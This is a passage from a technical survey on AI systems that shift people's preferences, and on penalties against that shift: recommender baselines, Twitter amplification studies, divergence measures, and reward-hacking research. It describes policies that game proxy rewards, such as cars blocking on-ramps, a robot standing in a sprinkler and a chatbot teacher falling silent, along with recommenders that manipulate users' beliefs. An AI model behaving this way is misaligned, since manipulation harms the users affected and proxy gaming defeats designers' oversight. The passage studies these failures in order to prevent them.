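With people there is a further difficulty, because a system can change the preferences by which they judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions to allow for this. Write s for the state of the outside world, a for the system's action, and c for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change both s and c, with probabilities

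T(s′, c′ | s, c, a),

where the primes mark the next step. The person's reward function R_c(s, a, s′) gives the value that someone in cognitive state c would put on that step. Two cognitive states can value the same step differently, even when they belong to the same person.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the inaction policy π₀ always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on that results from π₀. A policy influences the person if

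P(c₀, c₁, … | π) ≠ P(c₀, c₁, … | π₀).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition is deliberately broad, and it includes systems that gain nothing from changing people but change them as a side effect of the behavior that scores best.

The definition also depends on how designers measure preferences. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would infer from their feedback at the time. These techniques pick up hunger, fatigue and mistaken beliefs along with lasting values. A person who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten might therefore seem to have changed their reward function, which Carroll and colleagues consider debatable.

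In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a believer, and he returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing for a step. In that natural state, he never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, but once he is a believer he always wants to see them.

| | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy theory |
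|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's valuation | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob's valuation | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods do something like this. The first exposure loses 100 points, and every later one gains 100. Over ten steps, constant exposure scores 800 points, while leaving him alone scores 100. Constant exposure already scores higher with a horizon of three steps.

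When every step is scored by Bob's initial preferences, the system leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would turn him back into a believer against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because a believer whom the system has kept in that state will ask for more conspiracy theories.

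Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. He won't take up poetry by himself, but his AI assistant could persuade him to. Suppose Derek initially values each step as a poet v more than each step of his current life. If v is greater than zero, a system that scores by his initial preferences will encourage him to write poetry and keep encouraging him, because it is rewarded for satisfying his ambition and not for preserving it. After the first step, Derek no longer wants to be a poet and values his life at −10 per step, which totals −990 over the remaining 99 of 100 steps, while the system's own score keeps rising.

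An obvious repair is to score each step by the preferences that the person would have had by then without the system. In symbols, the system maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_c P(cₜ = c | π₀) × R_c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This allows people to change their minds for their own reasons. If Bob starts as a believer, he would return to his natural state after one step of inaction, so the system shows him a single conspiracy theory and then stops. But the result depends on which step counts as the beginning. Carroll and colleagues find that if the system replans at every step, treating the present as the beginning, it never stops. Bob is a believer at each new beginning, so the system delays stopping by one more step. Using inaction from the present step as the baseline treats all earlier influence as given, which here makes that influence permanent.

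Switching to the natural baseline doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would remain an ambitious man who doesn't write, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. The system still persuades him to become a poet, because the natural baseline is only used to judge what happens to him and doesn't require the system to leave him as he would have been.

### Rules that allow only harmless influence

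A designer can impose that requirement directly. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that maximizes real-time reward but may use only policies under which

P(c₀, c₁, … | π) = P(c₀, c₁, … | π₀).

This constraint excludes all influence by definition. It protects both Bob and Derek, because doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies it in either case. The same is true of most of the other examples. The constraint forbids small changes as well as large ones. Like a penalty on influence, it also forbids good changes, so a tutor or a therapy chatbot could not do its job.

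Carroll and colleagues propose a different rule, which permits influence as long as no version of the person objects. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_c(π) ≥ EU_c(π₀) for every cognitive state c that the person could reach,

where EU_c is the total reward that the person would expect, judging the whole course of events from state c. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some versions of the person without making it worse for others.

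The unambiguous-desirability rule sensibly forbids influence in a case where real-time reward wrongly favors it. Suppose a person in their natural state values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, a system maximizing real-time reward gets 185 points by influencing the person until the last step and only 50 by doing nothing, because the influenced version gives higher scores to both options.

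The rule can also permit helpful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor while undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is best, but all three prefer either career to staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage either choice, but the rule doesn't determine which one.

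For Bob, however, only inaction passes. Showing him one conspiracy theory in ten steps lowers natural Bob's total from 100 to −10 and raises believing Bob's from −1,000 to −800. Either version can veto an action, and each additional state a person could reach adds another veto, even if only the system's own manipulation could produce that state. A system that can change people in many ways is therefore permitted to do little, which may be the right result if the system is powerful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers might reconsider whether to build the system at all.

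I find their water-drinking example more worrying, because there the rule permits influence that it arguably shouldn't.

Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. An assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction by its own standard, so the policy passes. But the anxious Charlie values each of his days at −5, compared with −1 for the original Charlie.

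No rule based only on values and probabilities can be right in every case. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same values as Bob's, in which the system is a personal trainer. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. She doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. A baseline of inaction treats the two cases identically, as does any other rule that uses only these values and probabilities.

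### Whether the baseline exists

All these definitions assume that doing nothing is possible. It may not be possible for a feed, because a recommender has to show its users something, even if it is only a blank page. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

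Random recommendations are a common substitute for an ideal baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) define the ideal as how people's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. No such people exist, so the researchers use a recommender that picks at random, which at least has no aim of its own. In their simulation, users with a random feed still drifted away from their initial preferences, in the opposite direction from users whose feeds were optimized for engagement. A random feed also reflects the catalogue it draws from. If 60% of the available videos are about football, about 60% of the recommendations will be too, and creators may have made those videos because an earlier recommender favored them.

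The no-system baseline becomes harder to observe as a system spreads. Once everybody uses a recommender, switching it off for some people doesn't show what they would be like if they had never used it, because they keep the interests, habits and contacts acquired while using it. This experiment measures a different baseline, in which the system is inactive from the present step on. To observe the no-system baseline, a firm has to choose a group before launch and withhold the recommender from them.

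If the baseline is a world without a firm's service, other services may take its place. People without one video app may spend the time on another, with a similar recommender and a similar effect on them. If the rival is a perfect substitute, removing one firm's system changes nothing, so its measured influence is zero. Hardt and colleagues' finding that this kind of competition removes a firm's performative power rests on the same substitution. Zero is a reasonable measure of how much one firm can do, but it would be a poor defense of two firms that both push their users in the same direction.

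### How studies of social media feeds chose a baseline

Twitter did set aside a group in advance. When it introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left out a random 1% of its users, who went on seeing posts from the accounts they followed in reverse chronological order. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. Their measure was

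amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1.

A value of 100% means that the ranked feed doubled the tweets' reach. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranked feed amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart.

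However, the ranking also affected the chronological group, because its members followed people with ranked feeds, who passed on what the algorithm had shown them. Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. In an extreme case, ranking could get the whole platform talking about one subject, and comparing the two groups would show almost no difference. This problem affects any baseline taken from people who are in contact with the system's users.

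Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study changed over time, partly in response to the experiment. The researchers measured only exposure, and a party whose tweets reach more people hasn't necessarily changed their minds. The study therefore gives a baseline for a first step in influencing people, but not for the later steps.

Their results also depended on how they added up the tweets. When they measured each politician separately, they found no significant association between party and amplification. The two results are compatible because politicians in one party may reach largely the same people while those in another reach different ones. Anyone who penalized a recommender for political amplification would have to choose between these measures, even with the chronological feed as the baseline.

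A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it gives more space to accounts that post more often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in users' ranked timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. News outlets were much more dominant in the chronological timelines, which were also open to a kind of spam that the ranked ones resisted. By this measure, an outlet that posts every ten minutes can seem disadvantaged by ranking when it has only lost the advantage of posting so often.

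Other researchers have compared feeds with a different recommender or with no platform at all. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures the effect of ranking, while using no platform as the baseline also includes the effects of the posts, the contacts and the time spent there.

### Ranking systems with an imperfect baseline

A designer choosing between two recommenders may only need to know which one changes people more, rather than the exact amount of influence, and a flawed baseline can often show this. Suppose that three candidate recommenders would bring the invented reader's politics share to 45%, 36% and 28%, and that the true share without a recommender is 30%.

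| Share the candidate produces | Distance from no system (30%) | Distance from random feed (25%) | Distance from chronological feed (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15 points | 20 points | 7 points |
| 36% | 6 points | 11 points | 2 points |
| 28% | 2 points | 3 points | 10 points |

Measuring from the random feed gives the wrong distance for every candidate but still ranks them correctly. Measuring from the chronological feed ranks the best candidate last. With a single quantity like this one, a wrong baseline reverses the order of two candidates only if their midpoint lies between the wrong baseline and the true one. Candidates that differ greatly and lie on the same side of both baselines are therefore easy to rank.

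Simulations provide some evidence for this. Carroll and colleagues (2022) scored four recommenders first by how well the chosen items would have suited users' initial preferences, then by how well the items would have suited the preferences users develop with a random feed. The recommenders ranked in the same order on both scores. Two of the four had been trained to do well on both, which weakens this evidence. But the other two had not, and on both scores the short-sighted recommender ranked above the one that planned ahead.

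The researchers also replaced the users' true preferences with estimates from a learned model. Both recommenders trained with a penalty still scored higher than both trained without one. The two penalized recommenders swapped places, but their true scores were close. The advantage of penalized training can therefore hold despite errors in estimating preferences, though this test doesn't show that it would hold with the wrong baseline.

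A baseline must be more accurate for training than for ranking a few finished systems. A penalty for distance from the random feed's 25% rewards a recommender for bringing the reader to 25%, even though the reader would have reached 30% without the recommender. The penalty itself then becomes a reason to influence people, and stronger training makes the recommender reproduce the baseline's error more exactly. Carroll and colleagues hedge by combining the initial and random-feed baselines with ordinary engagement. This works best when the baselines' errors are in different directions, but both baselines are too low for the invented reader. Their average is 22.5%, which is further from the true 30% than the random feed's 25%.

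## Penalizing shifts in the data distribution

Once designers have chosen a baseline, they can add a penalty for moving away from it to the training objective. The model then minimizes

PR(θ) + κ × d(D(θ), D₀),

where PR(θ) is the performative risk, D₀ is the distribution of data under the baseline, d measures the distance between two distributions, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. At κ = 0, the model gains from steering as before. At a very high κ, accuracy hardly counts, and the best model is the one that keeps the data closest to the baseline. (A penalty on the size of the model's parameters, as in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025), is a different method because it limits the model rather than its effect on people.)

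### Choosing a distance

The choice of distance determines which changes in people the objective penalizes. Suppose one in 1,000 readers of a news service reads only politics, and politics makes up 30% of everyone else's reading. The table compares four ways a recommender might change these readers.

| Change | Difference in means | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
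| All the 30% readers move to 31% | 1.0 point | 1.0 point | infinite | infinite |
| Half of the 30% readers move to 10%, half to 50% | 0 | 20 points | infinite | infinite |
| Politics-only readers rise to 1 in 100 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Politics-only readers rise to 1 in 10 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 0.37 | 9.8 |

The difference in means is the easiest to estimate, since it needs only two averages, but it does not detect the polarization in the second row. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it does detect polarization. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mostly use it to measure how strongly people respond to a model.

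KL and chi-squared depend on how many times more common each value has become. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new distribution, and chi-squared is the average ratio minus one. Neither measures how close values are to each other, such as 30% and 31%. Both are infinite if the new distribution includes a value that never occurred under the baseline. They are more useful for detecting rare behavior that becomes common, and chi-squared is more sensitive to this change. Between the last two rows, KL grows 26-fold and chi-squared 121-fold.

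KL and chi-squared are also harder to estimate. In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009), Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues note that one standard estimate of KL can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly and becomes harder to apply as the number of features grows. They compute the Wasserstein distance from samples by solving a linear program. This is simple even with many features, but an accurate estimate then needs far more data.

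A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, but the reverse is false, as the first row shows. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, give the relation

Wasserstein distance ≤ (largest possible distance between two people ÷ 2) × √(chi-squared).

All four measures miss changes that cancel out across the population. If half the readers moved from 20% to 40% while the other half moved from 40% to 20%, every reader would have changed but the distribution would be the same. Hardt and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance is only a lower bound on the average change per person, so a designer who cares about individuals has to compare each person with their own baseline.

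### What the developer has to know

To train a model with this penalty, a developer has to know how D(θ) changes with the parameters, including ones nobody has deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that methods needing a mathematical model of the distribution map usually have to estimate it from samples, which adds error.

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, reduce what the developer needs to know. In their simplest case, each person's data are

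z = u + Π(θ),

where u is what the data would have been without the model and Π(θ) is the shift that the model causes. The developer then needs a formula for the shift but not for the distribution of people. An older method needs both. In an example with normally distributed data, the variance of its estimates grows with the square of the number of features, while the variance of the newer estimates doesn't depend on that number.

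Cyffers and colleagues use their method to minimize performative risk, but the same formula would also supply a penalty on influence, because if everyone moves by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance is the size of Π(θ). A developer who can compute this penalty therefore also has what is needed to steer people efficiently. If the formula is wrong, the penalty misses the change that matters, for example when half the readers move in one direction and half in the opposite direction.

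### The penalty in the drug example

With yes-or-no outcomes, a distribution is just one number, so every distance measures the same gap on a different scale. Take the squared gap between the recovery rate p and the uninfluenced rate s as the penalty. With all rates again counted from 50%, the company minimizes

(θ − p)² + (1/4 − p²) + κ(p − s)².

When α is positive, p − s equals α(θ − s). Substituting this and the formula for p gives

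(1 − 2α)θ² − 2(1 − α)sθ + κα²(θ − s)² + 1/4,

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best forecast:

θ = [(1 − α)s + κα²s] / [(1 − 2α) + κα²],

provided that the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0% and 100%.

For the drug with α = 0.3 and s = 0.2 (an uninfluenced rate of 70%), κ = 0 gives the performatively optimal forecast of 85%. With κ = 10, the forecast falls to 74.6% and the recovery rate to 71.4%. As κ grows further, both approach 70%, the stable forecast. Here the penalty works as intended, removing the reason to exaggerate and leaving an honest forecast.

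It does so slowly, however. The exaggeration that remains is

θ − s = αs / [(1 − 2α) + κα²],

which never reaches zero, and bringing it below one point takes a κ of about 62. Near the true forecast, a squared penalty is almost flat, while the gain from exaggerating is not. If the company instead pays κ times the gap itself, without squaring it, the penalty rises at a constant rate from the start, and any κ of at least 0.4 makes 70% exactly the best forecast.

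### When people react against the forecast

Suppose now that a navigation service publishes the chance that a road will be clear. Without a forecast, the road is clear on 70% of days. Drivers crowd onto it when the forecast is good, so α is negative. With α = −0.3, the formula in ordinary percentages is

chance of a clear road = 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × (100% − forecast).

The honest forecast is a 60.8% chance of a clear road, because announcing that figure leaves the road clear on 60.8% of days. But to keep the road clear on 70% of days, the service has to announce a 30% chance, which deters drivers who would otherwise have filled the road.

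| Weight of the penalty | Forecast | Days on which the road is clear | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 58.8% | 61.4% | 0.238 |
| κ = 10 | 48.4% | 64.5% | 0.255 |
| κ = 100 | 34.3% | 68.7% | 0.333 |
| κ without limit | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.370 |

A heavy penalty therefore rewards a false forecast that keeps the world at the baseline. Even a light penalty makes the forecast less honest, because the unpenalized forecast is already below 60.8% and the penalty pushes it lower. As the penalty grows without bound, the service's error ends up above 0.25, the error it would get by announcing 50% every day.

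Tsoy and colleagues note that under negative feedback, no forecast in their model can be unbiased and also cause no shift. How far apart the two forecasts are depends on the response formula. In this formula, drivers leave the road at its uninfluenced rate only when the forecast is the mirror image of that rate, 30% instead of 70%. Drivers might instead respond only to news that differs from what they already expect:

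chance of a clear road = 70% − 0.3 × (forecast − 70%).

A forecast of 70% would then be true and would change nothing, and a heavy penalty would lead to it.

Whatever the formula, the goal of making a true forecast can conflict with the goal of causing no shift. A true forecast equals the resulting rate, and a forecast that causes no shift leaves that rate at the baseline. A forecast can therefore meet both goals only if announcing the baseline rate leaves people at the baseline. The responsive coin fails this condition even though its feedback is positive. A developer could test the condition before training by publishing the baseline rate for a while and checking whether the rate changes.

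If it doesn't, one fix is to measure the shift from the rate that an honest forecast produces. For the road, this baseline is 60.8%, and a heavy penalty then makes the forecast honest. But the penalty no longer counts the effects that an honest forecast itself has on people. In the hospital example, where high estimates of the risk of death lead doctors to withdraw treatment, forecasts that are true only because they cause deaths would go unpenalized.

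### Penalizing the states that a policy reaches

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can change people gradually, through a long series of recommendations. For such a system, the counterpart of D(θ) is the policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy is in each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σₜ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)].

Here s is a state, a is an action, the function 1(…) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the state includes users' current beliefs or tastes, a recommender that changes them also changes its occupancy measure.

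Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize the distance between this measure and the same measure for a trusted policy. They study reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward used in training (the proxy) but badly on what its designers want (the true reward). Steering can be a form of reward hacking. For example, clicks may be a fair sign of satisfaction among users of an ordinary feed but stop being one after a recommender has changed those users.

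Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. For any policy that stays within those states and actions,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 0.25, the term subtracted is 0.4. A proxy gain of 0.45 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.08, while a proxy gain of 0.3 could go with a true loss.

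The proof splits off the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. Under the trusted policy, this part averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a different distribution can raise its average by at most √χ² standard deviations, which limits how much of the proxy gain can be spurious. The training objective follows directly:

maximize proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

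where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the trusted policy. A more reliable proxy needs a lighter penalty.

The guarantee protects against doing worse than the trusted policy but doesn't ensure an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy is better on both rewards, yet the right-hand side of the guarantee never rises above zero.

Developers of chatbots usually penalize a different quantity, the KL divergence between the actions that the new and the trusted policy would choose in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind, at any strength, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. Small differences in each action can add up to a very different state. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the trusted one by this measure but takes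 patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a recommender that makes each day's articles slightly angrier could stay close to the trusted policy in its actions while changing its readers a great deal.

They tested both kinds of penalty in five simulations. In traffic control, the proxy is average speed, and cars trained without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic fast. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. In a small gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The chatbot's proxy is a small model of human preferences, and its true reward is a larger model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

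| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

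Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the trusted one. The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four simulations where the two differ. (They are equivalent for the chatbot because each episode is a single response, so its row compares only chi-squared with KL.) The occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible improvement in the diabetes simulation but little of it in the pandemic one, where good policies probably have to go well beyond what the trusted policy does.

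These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, since each is for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the weight this way. They train against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and choose r by how well the resulting policy does in that worst case. The values they chose range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

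Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the original method. It estimates the divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's. The penalty should be infinite wherever the trusted policy never goes, but some policies still went there because the discriminator was undertrained. Training it more thoroughly made such visits much rarer. But the error bound the paper proves for the estimate shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

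Strong optimization makes this weakness worse, since a policy gains most by finding places where the estimated penalty is too low. If the record of the trusted policy's states is out of date, the penalty can also reward interference, as a starting-state baseline does.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

The KL penalties used in training chatbots have a further problem. The reference is usually a language model trained to predict human text, and such a model may not be trustworthy in every way that people are. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can be close in KL to the model, and the model close to people, without the policy being close to people. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1%. A new policy that also takes it 1% of the time has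 a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the people.

Reinforcement learning can also make such an action much more common. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy under a KL penalty. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential function of the output's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Outputs that the reference model never produces stay impossible, but unlikely ones can become common if their reward is high enough.

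Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting a policy's KL divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator does little to constrain the policy in unfamiliar situations. Such an imitator considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. When something happens for the first time, one hypothesis is that people will go on behaving as they always have, and another is that from then on they will do whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, and the second takes only a somewhat longer program to express, so the imitator has to give it some probability. A policy can therefore switch to almost perfect reward maximization with a KL divergence that depends on the length of the extra program, regardless of how well the people behaved.

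More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have never happened before become rarer only extremely slowly as the data grows. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than limiting KL, because the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

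To look for a similar effect in a real model, they trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. Another copy of Mixtral played the student, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for each conversation. Ten nats is enough to make a behavior nearly certain even if the original model shows it only once in 22,000 conversations.

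The agents learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing as well. An empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the original model came from the first few silent turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the original model also predicted more silence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per word was lower. A low average divergence per word can therefore hide a lasting change in behavior. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching to be better than that of the agent with a 20-nat limit 89% of the time.

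Human teachers presumably fall silent in this way less than once in 22,000 conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from people than from the model of people. But the experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, but its simplicity does not come from maximizing reward. The researchers also ran only a few agents and left out one that had learned too little, and real language models are far from ideal Bayesian imitators.

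A chi-squared penalty would be much larger than a KL penalty for such a switch. Making a 1-in-22,000 behavior certain gives a KL divergence of 10 nats, but the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues penalize, is about 148. The chi-squared penalty would not solve the underlying problem, because a policy could still copy the imitator's mistakes without being penalized.

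Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If the set includes an accurate model, a policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. It may ask often in a new situation, but less often over time. The exact method requires too much computation to run. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

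## Penalizing shifts in users' preferences

A recommender's logs record people's choices but not their preferences, so penalizing changes in preferences requires a user model. The model infers preferences from choices and forecasts how a different recommender would change them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) build such a model and use it to train recommenders. This lets a developer estimate a recommender's influence before anyone uses the recommender, but errors in the user model carry over into the penalty.

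### From choices to a penalty

The method represents a user's preferences at step t as a vector, u_t, and the item the user chooses as another vector, x_t. The user's engagement with the item is the dot product x_t · u_t, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The first step is to assume a choice model, a rule that connects preferences to choices:

probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β x · u_t),

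where β measures how consistently people choose what suits them. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of two kinds of item, with engagement of 0.9 and 0.4. With β = 4, the user picks the better kind 88% of the time, and with β = 1 only 62% of the time.

Next, the researchers train a neural network on records of past feeds and choices. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. The choice model turns these probabilities into a forecast of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the forecasts fit the recorded choices. This method doesn't require data on users' actual preferences or a hand-written rule for how those preferences change.

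The network can then simulate users of a recommender that nobody has deployed. The recommender proposes a feed, the network samples a choice, the choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would develop.

The penalty also needs a baseline for each simulated user, and Carroll and colleagues use two. One network works backwards from a user's later choices to their initial preferences, u₀. Another estimates the natural preferences, n_t, that the same user would have developed with a random feed. For either baseline b_t, the "distance" between the user's actual preferences and the baseline is

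D = Σₜ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · b_t].

This is how much better the chosen items suit the user's actual preferences than they would have suited the baseline ones. Subtracting a multiple of each distance from engagement, then rescaling, gives the training objective:

maximize Σₜ E[x_t · u_t + w₁ x_t · u₀ + w₂ x_t · n_t].

The researchers give all three terms equal weight, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance.

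### A distance that can be negative

D can be negative, and it can be zero even when the two sets of preferences differ, so it is not a true distance between them. It compares how well the recommended items suit each set, rather than comparing the preferences themselves. If a user's preferences have turned by 40 degrees and the recommender shows items halfway between the old and new directions, the items suit both equally and D is zero. A recommender can therefore reduce its penalty by choosing different items, even if the user's preferences have already changed.

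The signed difference also limits how heavy the penalty can be. If the two multiples add up to more than 1, current engagement enters the objective with a negative weight, and the recommender scores higher when users enjoy its items less.

An item can score well on all three terms only if the user's current preferences agree with both baselines. The recommender therefore has an incentive to keep users' preferences at the baselines.

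### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect their future feeds to satisfy. The consistency of their choices, β, is highest when their preferences are near 270°, where it reaches 4, and has a weaker peak of 1 near 80°. Consistent users bring more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users' preferences to 270°, where their choices are easier to predict.

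The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step trajectories, using 7,500 to train the networks and the rest to check them. They then trained recommenders that plan ahead, using reinforcement learning, and short-sighted ones that count only the present step. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 trajectories, for the case with exact knowledge of how users change. Engagement is at most 1 per step, so the maximum in each of the first three columns is 10.

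| Recommender | Engagement | Initial-preference score | Natural-preference score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by driving users into one region of the circle, and the items they ended up choosing would not have suited their initial preferences at all. The penalty reduced that engagement by 30% but kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalized recommender's distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so its items would have suited users' initial preferences better than the preferences they had at the time.

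The penalty raised the short-sighted recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. This can happen because a recommender that maximizes engagement one step at a time doesn't necessarily maximize total engagement. The penalty also protected users less in this case, and Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

### Errors in the user model

To test the effect of a wrong choice model, the researchers gave the network incorrect values of β. It still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference did, though larger errors in β made the predictions worse. Wrong choice models also predicted choices less accurately, which a firm could detect in its own data.

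That check is limited because different preferences can lead to the same choices. In the formula above, doubling β and halving every number in u_t leaves all choices unchanged. The simulation avoids this by giving all preferences the same length, and the wrong models it tested had the right formula with the wrong β. Real people might click on something because it annoys them or is at the top of the page, and a model that leaves out those reasons would count the click as a preference. This problem is general, and *MTRec* (2025), which infers the inner reward that users get from recommendations, notes that directly evaluating such a model is almost impossible because there are no true values to compare it with.

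Errors in forecasting how preferences change were more serious. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders entirely against the learned user model, they could compare the model's estimates with the simulated users' true scores.

| Score | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, true | Penalized, estimated | Penalized, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
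| Natural preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

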